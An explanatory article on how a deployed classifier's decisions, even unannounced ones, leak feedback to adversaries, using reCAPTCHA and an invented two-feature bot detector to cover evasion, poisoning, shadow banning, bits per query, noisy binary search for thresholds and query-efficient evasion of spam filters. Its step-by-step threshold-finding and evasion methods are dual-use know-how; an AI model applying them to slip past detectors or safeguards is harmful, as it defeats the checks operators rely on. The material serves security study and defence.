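# How a Deployed Classifier's Decisions Give Adversaries Feedback, with reCAPTCHA v3 as an Example

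## Classifiers that guard a service, and the people who probe them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. To build one with machine learning, developers give a training algorithm examples with known labels, such as emails marked as spam or legitimate, and the algorithm fits a sorting rule to them, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. The fitted rule is called a model, and a model in live use is a deployed classifier. Email providers use deployed classifiers to filter spam, banks use them to look for fraudulent payments, and websites use them to tell people from automated programs (bots) before anyone opens an account or buys a ticket.

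Some people who submit inputs to a classifier want it to misclassify them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 and also lists real-world cases. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me, which several US state agencies used to verify people claiming unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or submitted pictures and videos of other people.

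Websites embed Google's reCAPTCHA to tell human visitors from bots. The first version made every visitor read distorted text. The second showed most visitors a checkbox and gave the doubtful ones an image challenge. Google dropped the distorted text because, by the time of the checkbox, software could solve the hardest variant with 99.8% accuracy, as *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) reported. The third version, which Google announced in *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018), shows the visitor nothing and gives the website a score. reCAPTCHA is now part of a larger product, Google Cloud Fraud Defense. Websites usually use it on login pages, registration forms, password resets and checkouts, according to Help Net Security's *Forget traffic lights, Google’s reCAPTCHA may ask for hand gestures* (2026). Google says the fraud detection behind reCAPTCHA protects more than 14 million domains, according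 to IT-Administrator's *reCAPTCHA per QR-Code und Google-Pflicht*.

### From an input to a decision

reCAPTCHA's software is not open, so a much smaller detector is easier to think with. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, draw one that uses only two features, a feature being a measured property of the input. The features are the speed at which the visitor's mouse moves and the time the visitor takes to click. Their classifier is linear, which means that it weighs the two measurements, adds them up and compares the sum with a fixed value. The drawing is an illustration and comes without weights, so the numbers below are invented.

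Let *t* be the click time in seconds and *v* the mouse speed in thousands of pixels per second. Suppose training has produced this rule:

score = 0.4 + *t* − 0.2*v*

Anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. A score near 0 means the visitor is very likely a bot, and a score near 1 very likely a person. A visitor who moves the mouse at 1,000 pixels per second and clicks after 0.6 seconds scores 0.8. A crude script that moves the mouse at 2,000 pixels per second and clicks after 0.05 seconds scores 0.05.

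Before the score affects the visitor or the script, the operator of the website has to choose a threshold, the score at which the treatment of an input changes. With a threshold of 0.5, the website accepts the visitor and rejects the script. This treatment is the decision. Besides accepting or rejecting an input, an operator can ask for more proof, such as a code sent by text message, or let the input through and quietly discard it later.

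On a graph with mouse speed *v* on the horizontal axis and click time *t* on the vertical axis, each possible visitor is a point and the threshold is the straight line *t* = 0.1 + 0.2*v*. Only visitors on or above the line get in. The line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision flips. It depends on both the model and the threshold. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.7, the line moves up by 0.2 seconds at every speed, even without retraining the model.

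Real detectors have more features and curved boundaries. In Sethi and Kantardzic's experiments, a mouse-movement dataset has 26 features and the spam data has 57. Nobody can draw a boundary in 57 dimensions, but a rejected input still has to cross it to be accepted.

Wherever the operator sets the threshold, the classifier will misjudge some visitors. Someone who plays a lot of computer games might move the mouse at 2,000 pixels per second and click after 0.4 seconds. That person scores 0.4, and the website turns them away. This is a false positive, an alarm about something harmless. If the crude script's author adds a pause so that it clicks after 0.6 seconds, it scores 0.6 and gets in. This is a false negative, a harmful input that raises no alarm. A threshold of 0.7 would stop the modified script, but it would also turn away an ordinary visitor who moves the mouse at 1,000 pixels per second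 and clicks after 0.45 seconds. Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the operator needs a better model or better features.

### The adversary uses the public entrance

The author of the patient script is an adversary, someone who wants the website to accept an input that its operator is trying to keep out. Sethi and Kantardzic describe their adversary by knowledge, goals and resources. The adversary knows which features the classifier uses and what range each can take, but not the type of model, its weights or its training data. The goal is to cause varied false negatives, because an operator can blacklist a single input that keeps coming back. The adversary has the same resources as any customer, and can submit inputs and find out whether the website accepted them, until the money runs out or the operator notices.

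The assumption about features is the most generous of these. It seems fair enough for a spam filter, whose features are more or less the words in a dictionary, but it is a lot to assume for a commercial bot detector whose operator does not publish the full list of signals. In the two-feature example, the adversary only guesses that click time matters, and happens to be right. The adversary then tries values from the normal range of human reaction times and watches which ones are accepted.

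The altered input must also still do its job, a constraint that is easy to overlook in the research literature, much of which is about images. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) gives the standard definition there, in which the altered input must lie within a small distance ε of the original and still receive the wrong label. A bot's author cares about whether the altered input works, not about distance as such. A script that waits half a second still registers the fake account, only more slowly, whereas a spam email without its sales pitch is useless even if it gets through. Vassilev and colleagues make the same point about security applications in general, where an altered program or network connection must still work.

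Each input that someone submits to the classifier is a query. An adversary's query may be a real attack or an attempt to learn something about the classifier, which security researchers often call a probe. Nothing in a single query shows whether it is an attack or a probe, and an honest visitor's query looks much the same.

A service has to respond to strangers because it exists to serve them. A registration form must either admit an honest newcomer or tell them that something more is needed, and an adversary receives the same responses. Encryption does not prevent this, because it keeps outsiders from reading a message on its way to the recipient, and here the adversary is the recipient. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that any web application built to reach as many users as possible is open to this kind of attack.

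The operator can still limit how many responses a stranger gets, though a service open to the public cannot set that limit at zero. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* assumes a security system that logs its queries and can slow down or cut off a suspicious client.

### What the adversary has to work with

The difficulty of the adversary's task depends heavily on what they can see. Researchers usually distinguish several levels of access, and the patient script illustrates the differences between them.

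The strongest adversary has full knowledge of the model, or white-box access. With the formula and the threshold, an adversary can calculate, without sending a query, that a script moving the mouse at 2,000 pixels per second must wait half a second to pass. Vassilev and colleagues regard white-box access as a very strong assumption and say that researchers make it mainly to test systems against the worst case. It does sometimes hold. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) points to models that developers compress and ship to smartphones, where a skilled owner may be able to extract them. *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (2020) says the same of phishing detectors that run on the user's device, and adds a grey-box case in which the adversary knows the rules but not the current weights.

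An adversary with less access cannot look inside the classifier but receives the score for each query. Attacks that use these scores are called score-based. Suppose the adversary lengthens the crude script's pause from 0.05 to 0.15 seconds. The score rises from 0.05 to 0.15, which is still far below the threshold, so the website still rejects the script. But the adversary now knows that a longer click time raises the score, and roughly how much each extra tenth of a second adds. Some cloud companies that rent out models routinely return such confidence scores to their customers.

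Without the score, the same two queries both return "reject", and the adversary cannot tell whether the longer pause helped, hurt or made no difference. An attack that relies only on such decisions is called decision-based, or hard-label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argued that these attacks deserved far more attention, because most methods of the time needed either the details of the model or its scores, and in most real settings an adversary has neither. For example, an adversary may see only whether a social media filter removes a post, or whether a phone unlocks. Some algorithms can work from decisions alone, but they have to take a less direct route than following a score upwards.

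An adversary who gets no answers from the real detector, or chooses not to ask for any, can record some people and some scripts clicking on things, train a private two-feature detector on the recordings, and find out what gets past it. This private detector is a substitute model. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes why it is useful: inputs that fool one model can also fool another, even one of a very different design, if both do the same task. In the example, the substitute's line would probably fall near the real one, since people and scripts differ in the same ways in the recordings and on the real website. But an adversary who never hears back from the website can't know how far off the substitute is.

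The term "black-box" covers more than one of these situations, which causes some confusion. In Sethi and Kantardzic's black-box setting, the classifier returns only accept or reject. In its own black-box setting, *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* assumes that the adversary can read the classifier's score, and it describes this assumption as widely used. A success rate measured with access to scores does not carry over to a website that keeps its scores private.

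### Probing a model and poisoning it

So far, the adversary has searched for inputs that fall on the favourable side of a finished model's boundary. An adversary can also try to move the boundary by tampering with the model's training data. If someone slipped a thousand recordings of fast scripts into the training set with the label "human", the training algorithm would fit a different boundary, and crude scripts might then pass without pausing. Vassilev and colleagues call this poisoning, and they call the attack on a finished model evasion. Sethi and Kantardzic use the older terms "causative" and "exploratory", respectively.

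Poisoning can aim to make a classifier unreliable, rather than to get a particular input accepted. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters that used spam emails stuffed with long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. A filter that learned from these emails began to associate the ordinary words with spam and to block legitimate mail. The attackers wanted to cause enough false positives that people would stop using the filter.

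Poisoning and probing call for different defences. Sethi and Kantardzic think an operator can prevent poisoning by carefully curating the training data and restricting access to it. This looks optimistic for a company that collects its data from the open internet, but the company can at least try to protect that data. Doing so does nothing against probing, because someone who probes never touches the training data and only uses the service as customers do.

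The separation is less clear when an operator retrains the model on live traffic, as many have to because both visitors and bots change over time. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors for attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant, because its normal readings drift as it ages. An adversary can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining, so that the detector later treats a real attack as normal. On a website that retrains in this way, a query the adversary used to learn about the classifier may become training data within days.

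## Why a decision that nobody announces is still feedback

Suppose the website with the two-feature detector stops telling people that it has turned them away. Everyone who submits the registration form sees the same message, "Thank you for registering", and the operator then discards every registration that scored below 0.5. Whoever wrote the crude script can still find out whether the registration was discarded by trying to log in.

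Sethi and Kantardzic write that a black-box classifier gives "tacit Accept/Reject feedback" on whatever people submit to it. They use the phrase without arguing for it. An argument for it needs four premises:

1. The decision changes what happens to the input.
2. The adversary wants a particular result and can usually tell whether it came about.
3. The adversary chooses the inputs and can try again.
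4. The rule stays the same long enough for one result to bear on the next query.

If all four hold, the adversary learns from the decisions even if nobody announces them. But each fails in some situations. Some failures leave the adversary with nothing to learn from, while others only slow the adversary down.

Almost by definition, using a classifier to guard something means letting its decisions change what happens to the input. An operator who treats every registration the same way is not guarding the form, even if a classifier is running in the background.

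An adversary can usually tell what happened because they want something from the website, such as a working account or a ticket, and can see whether they got it. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) formalize this for decision-based attacks in *The Adaptive Arms Race*. They define a function ψ, which equals +1 if the classifier puts the altered input into the class the adversary wants and −1 if it does not, and note that the adversary can always evaluate ψ as long as the model responds. In their experiments the classifier labels images, so the adversary evaluates ψ by reading the label. On a website that doesn't announce its decisions, the adversary can try to log in, which takes longer but usually gives the same value.

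The adversary also knows that the registration comes from a script, while the operator has to predict whether it does. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) explains that automated decisions rest on predictions because nobody on the deciding side knows the truth at the time. When the script's registration goes through, the adversary immediately learns of a false negative that the operator may never discover.

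An adversary learns much more from repeated attempts when they can choose the inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic give the example of two spam emails that differ only in the word "Sale". If the filter flags only the email that contains it, the sender knows that the word matters. Someone who could only see which of other people's emails were flagged would have to guess which of many differences was responsible.

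Operators have good reasons to keep the rule the same. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call it best practice to freeze a model after validation, because retraining can introduce new faults, and they therefore assume that every query in an attack goes to the same function. Even if an operator retrains the two-feature detector, the new version still has to separate people from scripts, so its line, like a substitute model's, will probably lie near the old one. If it does, what the adversary learned about the old line is outdated but still useful.

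### What the adversary sees has to depend on the decision

An unannounced decision leaks only if something that the adversary can perceive depends on it. Take a single input *x*, say the patient script, which gets in at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Let *o* stand for anything that the script's author might perceive afterwards. The outcome leaks the decision only if, for at least one *o*,

P(*o* | *x*, accept) ≠ P(*o* | *x*, reject)

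The left side is the probability that the author perceives *o* if the website accepts *x*, and the right side is the same probability if the website rejects *x*. The thank-you message has probability 1 on both sides, so it leaks nothing. A working login leaks a lot, since it might have probability 0.98 after an acceptance, because a few confirmation emails get lost, and 0 after a rejection.

The comparison between acceptance and rejection has to use the same input. A form may take longer to process a long username than a short one, but if a given username takes equally long whether the website accepts or rejects it, someone who times the form learns nothing about the classifier. A registration may also fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as a username that is already taken, and an adversary who attributes that failure to the classifier has misread the result.

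A decision gives an adversary feedback if it changes anything the adversary can perceive, by any route and at any later time, so an operator finds it very hard to remove every difference. If the operator hides the score and the error message, the adversary can still check whether the script can log in. The operator could remove that difference too by letting the login work whatever the classifier decides, but the script would then have a working account. The adversary would learn nothing only because the decision had changed nothing they could perceive.

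A detector used only for statistics is in this position. Suppose the website scores every registration, lets all of them through, and uses the scores only to estimate what share of its new accounts are automated. The two probabilities are then equal for every *o*, and the script's author could submit ten thousand registrations without learning where the threshold is. This prevents the inference completely, but it also admits every script, and it works only as long as nobody acts on the scores. If the operator goes through the log at the end of the month and deletes the accounts with low scores, the deletions give the script's author the same kind of feedback as an immediate rejection, only later.

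Some decisions prevent harm where the adversary can't see it. Someone who spreads a false rumour before an election wants strangers to believe it, and has no direct way to check, such as trying a login. If the platform hides the rumour from everyone else without telling its author, it prevents the harm while the author's own screen looks the same. This seems to be an operator's best hope of preventing harm without giving the adversary feedback.

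### Posts that only their author can see

Web forums have long hidden some decisions from the users they affect. According to *An end to shadow banning?* (Leerssen, 2023), "shadow banning" first meant a secret suspension, in which users could apparently go on posting although nobody else saw the posts. People now also use the term for milder measures, such as leaving an account out of search results or ranking its posts lower. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) reports that operators use shadow banning when they expect users to get round an open ban, for instance by creating a new account. Operators keep the ban secret to withhold the feedback that would prompt users to do this.

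Leerssen thinks secret suspensions are unlikely to fool anyone for long. Most users notice when all likes and replies stop, and they can then check by logging out, switching to a second account or asking a friend to look. These checks work because the post is hidden from other people but still visible to the user who wrote it. Hiding the post therefore delays an adversary by the time it takes to check, and keeps the decision secret only from someone who never thinks of checking.

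Sometimes a user learns of an unannounced decision without checking for one. Danny Mekić, a Dutch PhD student, wrote on X, formerly Twitter, about a European plan to combat child abuse. X told him nothing, but other users soon told him that they could not find him, as Universiteit Leiden (2025) reported.

On a much larger scale, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles from outside for three kinds of hiding. Twitter might leave an account out of the suggestions that appear while someone types a search, leave it out of the search results even when someone enters its exact name, or replace its tweets with a notice that they are unavailable. The share of accounts showing at least one of these ranged from 0.50% in the circle around members of the French parliament to 2.34% in the circles around randomly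 chosen accounts.

Le Merrer and colleagues say that their tests give no false positives, because every account they counted was harder to find at the time, though they concede that they may have missed subtler measures. But a bug can also make an account hard to find, and Twitter, which denied shadow banning, had attributed some cases to bugs. The researchers found, however, that the hidden accounts were clustered. In one group of 703 accounts that had replied to or shared one another's tweets, Twitter was hiding 45.4%, which would be practically impossible if a bug affected accounts at random. This suggests that some regular process was at work, although it could still have been a bug that affects accounts with something in common.

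They also trained a classifier to predict which accounts Twitter was hiding. It used 18 features from public profiles, such as the number of tweets and of accounts followed, and was trained on equal numbers of hidden and visible accounts. It was right 80.6% of the time on accounts it had not seen in training, compared with 50% for random guessing. No single feature was enough to identify the hidden accounts, and some may only correlate with whatever Twitter was measuring. Still, outsiders had collected decisions that Twitter had not announced and learned enough from them to predict others fairly well.

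Checks of this kind work because being left out of search results is all or nothing. Ranking a post lower is harder to detect. Leerssen points out that a post's visibility constantly changes and differs between readers, so a drop in views may also come from a bored audience, stronger competition or a general change to the ranking. In terms of the condition above, a count of 400 views might have a probability of 3% if the platform has demoted the post and 2% if it has not. The count depends on the decision, but a single count is only weak evidence of demotion.

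People draw conclusions from such counts anyway. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey in which users most commonly diagnosed their own shadow bans by a fall in engagement (44%), followed by looking from a second account (42%). *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) also uses posts' view counts to look for shadow banning on Twitter.

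Ibrahim and Girmay then showed how far these counts can mislead. They recorded the views of 2,753 political videos from 67 TikTok accounts every hour for most of April 2026, which gave them more than half a million observations. When they pooled these and compared the two sides of each controversy, one side seemed to get far fewer views, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The gap vanished when they gave each account a single value. The pooled analysis had treated each hourly count as independent evidence, even though a video's views barely change from one hour to the next. The side that looked suppressed also had larger accounts and, on one topic, posted mostly in Arabic. The result leaves open whether TikTok demotes individual posts, and Ibrahim and Girmay don't claim otherwise.

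An adversary who watches one account's view counts can easily make the same mistake, and may spend weeks adapting to a decision the platform never made. This obstacle is why the premise about telling what happened includes the word "usually", but it slows the adversary rather than stopping them. Ibrahim and Girmay could only observe other people's posts, whereas an adversary writes the posts and can repeat the comparison of the two "Sale" emails until the difference is clear despite the noise.

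The European Union now requires platforms to announce most of these decisions. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text of the Council of the EU, obliges hosting services to give users specific reasons for removing or demoting their content, no later than when the restriction begins. The article exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", meaning advertising spam. Leerssen reads this as a ban on shadow banning, with a narrow exception for persistent adversaries who might otherwise use the notices to work out the platform's methods by trial and error. He also suspects that platforms exaggerate their need for secrecy, because it also spares them bad press.

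In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X had broken Article 17 by silently hiding Mekić's account from search suggestions (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). Leerssen believes it was the first ruling of its kind (2024, *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*). Where Article 17 applies, the feedback is explicit, so what users can infer from silence matters mainly for spam and for platforms that ignore the rule.

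### Late answers, false answers and single attempts

An online shop might accept every order and cancel the suspicious ones a day later. A fraudster who orders with a stolen card gets the same confirmation as an honest customer and doesn't find out until the next day whether the shop cancelled the order. All four premises still hold despite the delay. Getting ten results takes ten days if the fraudster bases each order on the previous result, but only one day if they place ten different orders at once.

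The wait makes results harder to interpret, because other things can happen in the meantime. The card's owner may report the theft, leading the shop to cancel the order for a reason unrelated to its classifier. If the shop also changes its rule more often than it sends out cancellations, each result reflects a rule that no longer applies, and the adversary learns only what the old and new rules have in common. Otherwise, the adversary can still draw the same inference, but later.

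A website that recognises a bot can send it to a decoy page that looks like success instead of blocking it. This is a harder case because it directly challenges the premise that the adversary can tell what happened. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use a simple version in their experiments, where the classifier returns its second-ranked label when a query looks like part of an attack. They prefer this to refusing an answer because a refusal also gives the adversary information. They qualify their remark that the adversary can always evaluate ψ by saying that the attack converges on the best altered input if the model always returns its actual decision. An adversary who receives a false label can still evaluate ψ, but gets the wrong value.

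Whether a decoy blocks the inference or only delays it seems to depend on whether the adversary wants something beyond the page itself. A bot that buys concert tickets may get a convincing confirmation page, but its owner will find out by the night of the concert that there is no valid ticket. A bot that collects a shop's prices for a competitor needs only the information on the page. If the decoy page shows wrong but plausible prices, the competitor may never notice unless someone compares them with the prices an ordinary customer sees.

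An adversary who has only one attempt can't use the result of one query to improve the next. Suppose someone applies for a loan with an invented salary, at a bank that never considers the same person twice. A refusal is clear feedback, but the applicant has no next application to improve. The applicant can still practise on a substitute model before applying, as in earlier work that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe, where the attacker sends the target no queries beforehand.

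A limit of one attempt per person also depends on people keeping their results to themselves. A hundred applicants who each apply once and tell the others what happened can learn about as much as one applicant with a hundred attempts, provided that they don't all apply on the same day, so they count as a single adversary here. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues designed their defence to ignore accounts and internet addresses because adversaries can collude or open several accounts.

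### Feedback that changes the model, and copies of the model

People who study the fairness of algorithms often use the term "feedback loop" for something different. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) mentions the example of a system that keeps sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of how much crime there is. Police record the crimes they are there to see, the records become training data, and the next version of the model sends the police back. Baumann's thesis also discusses such loops as one explanation of how biases grow over time, although Pagan notes that some loops reduce a bias.

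In the policing example, the model changes, and the residents don't need to want anything from it or even know that it exists. An adversary who probes a classifier instead changes the inputs while the model stays the same. Frequent retraining on the system's own records therefore keeps the policing loop going but hinders an adversary, who has to find the boundary again each time it moves.

Copying a model for its own sake also starts with queries, but the goal is different from evasion. A rival company that wanted to sell the two-feature detector as its own product would have to reproduce the line at every mouse speed that a customer's visitors might have. The script's writer can choose one speed and needs only one click time that works at that speed. Sethi and Kantardzic write that an adversary who wants to evade a classifier has no use for a perfect copy, because they are only looking for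 inputs that the classifier treats as legitimate. A rough substitute model can help them find those inputs, and they can discard it once the script gets past the detector.

An operator who looks at the log may not be able to tell someone copying the model from someone trying to evade it, since both send long series of related queries. For the same reason, a defence against one can also work against the other. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues mention PRADA, a defence designed to detect model copying that turned out to work against evasion too.

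## How much one decision reveals

Information theory uses bits to measure how much an answer reveals. The answer to a yes-or-no question reveals one bit if yes and no were equally likely beforehand. Such an answer rules out half of the possibilities, so an adversary who starts with eight equally likely possibilities needs three bits to identify the right one.

If an adversary can tell apart *k* possible outcomes of a query to a classifier, the query reveals at most log₂ *k* bits. A website that only accepts or rejects can therefore reveal at most 1 bit per query. If it returns one of four score levels, it can reveal at most 2 bits, and if it returns one of eleven (0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0), at most about 3.46 bits. Response time can also add outcomes. If a website only accepts or rejects, but takes noticeably longer to reject a borderline score than a very low one, the adversary can distinguish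 three outcomes and learn at most about 1.58 bits.

The subject of the information matters as well as the amount. A score of 0.3 may reveal a lot about the model but nothing about the threshold. An acceptance or rejection reveals less in total, but it depends on both the model and the threshold.

Most answers stay below the ceiling because the adversary could partly predict them. Suppose 1% of an adversary's probes pass. A pass is a surprise worth log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred queries. A rejection is what the adversary expected anyway, and is worth about 0.014 bits. On average, a result is therefore worth

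0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.014 ≈ 0.08 bits

and the adversary needs about twelve queries to learn one bit. A detector that rejects almost everything is hard to learn from in this way, at least for someone who submits inputs at random. An adversary who chooses the inputs can look for ones that are about as likely to pass as to fail.

### Finding a threshold by halving

Suppose the operator of the two-feature detector has raised the threshold to 0.7. A script that moves the mouse at 2,000 pixels per second then has to wait at least 700 milliseconds before it clicks. The script's author knows only that the shortest pause that works is between 1 and 1,000 milliseconds, and that any longer pause also works. The best first query is a pause of 500 milliseconds, because either result rules out half of the candidates. Each later query splits the remaining candidates in the same way.

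| Query | Pause (ms) | Decision | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | reject | 500 |
| 2 | 750 | accept | 250 |
| 3 | 625 | reject | 125 |
| 4 | 688 | reject | 62 |
| 5 | 719 | accept | 31 |
| 6 | 704 | accept | 16 |
| 7 | 696 | reject | 8 |
| 8 | 700 | accept | 4 |
| 9 | 698 | reject | 2 |
| 10 | 699 | reject | 1 |

Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find the threshold to the millisecond. Nine are not always enough, because they can distinguish only 2⁹ = 512 possibilities. An author who started with a 1-millisecond pause and lengthened it by 1 millisecond at a time would need 700 queries. The first query has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, so its answer gives only about 0.01 bits of information.

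The script already gets in on the second query, with a pause of 750 milliseconds. The other eight queries save it 50 milliseconds per account, which may not be worth the trouble. The number of queries an adversary needs therefore depends on how good a result they want, which matters much more when there are many features.

### When some of the answers are wrong

Halving breaks down if even one answer is false. If the website had wrongly accepted the pause of 500 milliseconds, the author would have spent the other nine queries searching the wrong half. Suppose, then, that the website reverses a share *p* of its decisions at random. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, give the information in each answer as

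*I*(*p*) = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

and show that the best methods need log₂ *n* / *I*(*p*) queries to find one of *n* candidates, plus some terms that grow more slowly. For the 1,000 possible pauses, log₂ *n* is 9.97. If the website flips 10% of its answers, each carries about 0.53 bits, and the author needs about 19 queries. With 30% flipped, each answer carries about 0.12 bits, and the author needs about 84. With 50% flipped, an answer carries no information, and no number of queries will find the threshold. But the guard is then useless too, since it admits half of all scripts and turns away half of all people.

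If one answer in ten is wrong, nearly half of the information is lost, because the author doesn't know which answers are wrong and so has to doubt all of them.

*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares this kind of search to sending a message over an unreliable line. The position of the threshold is the message, each query is one use of the line, and the flipped answers are transmission errors. The error rate limits how much information the line can carry per use, however the sender encodes the message. The 19 and 84 queries are therefore the lowest possible averages for any method that is almost always right, and a real adversary will usually need more.

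*Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes a method by the information theorist Horstein that comes close to the minimum. The searcher keeps a probability for every candidate and always queries the point that splits the total probability in half. If 10% of answers are wrong and the website rejects the 500-millisecond pause, the candidates above 500 have a combined probability of 90% instead of 100%. The next pause to try is about 722 milliseconds, slightly shorter than the 750 in the table, because the threshold may still be in the lower half.

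Proving that such methods work is harder than it looks from the simple division. Dereniowski and colleagues point out a mistake in an earlier proof. The proof selects queries by their position and treats their answers as independent, but each query's position depends on the answers before it.

An adversary who knows none of this can repeat each query several times and take the majority answer. If 10% of answers are wrong and the script's author repeats each of the ten halving queries five times, that makes 50 queries, with about an 8% chance that at least one majority is wrong. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) shows that this method works in general but requires more queries than the best methods by a logarithmic factor, so the gap widens as the number of candidates grows.

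Being surer of the result also costs queries. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives a lower bound that includes the chance of error δ that the searcher will accept. It adds a second term to the division above:

2 log(1/δ) / ((1 − 2*p*) log((1 − *p*)/*p*))

The factor of 2 arises because the searcher has to check both sides of the threshold, here that a pause of 700 milliseconds passes and one of 699 does not. For a 1% chance of error, the minimum rises from about 19 to about 24 queries if 10% of answers are wrong, and from 84 to about 110 if 30% are. These figures are rough for 1,000 candidates because the bound is exact only for very large numbers of them.

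Errors are often more common after one decision than after the other. In the earlier example of the silent registration form, the login works with probability 0.98 after an acceptance and never after a rejection. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) extends the theory to such unequal error rates and shows that the minimum number of queries again depends on how much information each query can return. For the login, that is at most 0.93 bits, so if the site hides the announcement but leaves the login unchanged, the script's author needs about one extra query in ten. The view count from the same discussion reveals far less. Someone who checks only whether a post has exactly 400 views, which has a probability of 3% if the platform has demoted it and 2% if not, learns less than a thousandth of a bit.

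All these results assume that each error is independent of the others. If a website always gave the same wrong answer to the same input, an adversary would gain nothing by repeating the query. Beyond thresholds, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, prove a similar inverse relation between the information each query reveals and the number of queries needed for attacks on language models, and find it in measurements on seven models.

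### What the adversary needs to find when there are many features

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries an adversary needs to find just one good input on their preferred side of the boundary when the classifier has many features.

To say what "good" means, they give the adversary a cost function. The adversary has an ideal input *x*ᵃ, such as the spam email with the best sales pitch, and every change to it costs something. If changing feature *i* by one unit costs *a*ᵢ, the cost of an altered input *x* is

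*a*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢᵃ|

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that the classifier accepts. The adversary starts with one accepted and one rejected input and can query any others. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers "ACRE learnable", short for adversarial classifier reverse engineering, if some method always finds an accepted input of minimal cost in a polynomial number of queries. That number grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and the length of the classifier's description. If the method only guarantees a cost within *k* times the minimum, the family is ACRE *k*-learnable.

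In the two-feature example, let the ideal input be the crude script, which scores 0.05. With the threshold back at 0.5, it has to gain 0.45. Suppose the author assigns a cost of 1 to each extra second of waiting and a cost of 1 to each 1,000 pixels per second by which the script slows the mouse. Waiting one more second raises the score by 1, while slowing the mouse by 1,000 pixels per second raises it by only 0.2. The lowest-cost change is therefore to wait 0.45 seconds longer and leave the mouse alone, at a cost of 0.45. Waiting only 0.2 seconds longer and slowing the mouse to make up the rest would have a cost of 1.45.

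The same reasoning holds for any linear classifier whose features can take any numerical value. The adversary only ever needs to change the one feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Lowd and Meek use this to prove that such classifiers are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable for any ε above zero, so the adversary can get as close to the minimal cost as they like. Their method estimates each feature's relative weight by searching along that feature alone, much like the halving above, then changes the feature with the highest ratio. The number of queries is roughly the number of features times the number of halving steps per feature.

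Words in an email are different because each is either present or absent, so the adversary has no range of values to halve. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given word can ever change a linear filter's decision is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Even without learning which words matter, the adversary can use a polynomial number of queries to find a disguised email with at most twice the minimum number of changed words, provided every change counts equally. The adversary starts from a legitimate email and repeatedly undoes changes from the original spam, or swaps two changes for one, as long as the filter still accepts the result.

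Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated adversary didn't know the filters' nearly 290,000 features, so it tried ordinary English words from lists of 1,000 or 23,000. In the median run, disguising the email took at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible, and no run took more than 50% extra. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list, and the worst run took almost 6.5 million. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the adversary never found a word that made a difference, and the medians exclude these runs. A polynomial number of queries can evidently be very large, although Lowd and Meek say that they designed the method to be easy to analyse and that an adversary who knows something about spam could manage with far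 fewer.

Some classifiers defeat any such method. Lowd and Meek describe one that accepts only two of all the possible combinations of yes-or-no features. An adversary who knows one of the two has to guess the other. With 30 features there are about a billion combinations, and almost every guess is met with a rejection that reveals next to nothing. This is the most extreme case of the lopsided answer described above. No website could use such a classifier, because it would turn away practically every visitor.

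### Curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended these results to curved boundaries, as long as one of the two classes is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not in a ring. Both classes of a linear classifier are convex. A detector that accepts only behaviour within a certain distance of the average visitor has a convex accepted class, and one that rejects everything within a certain distance of a known attack has a convex rejected class.

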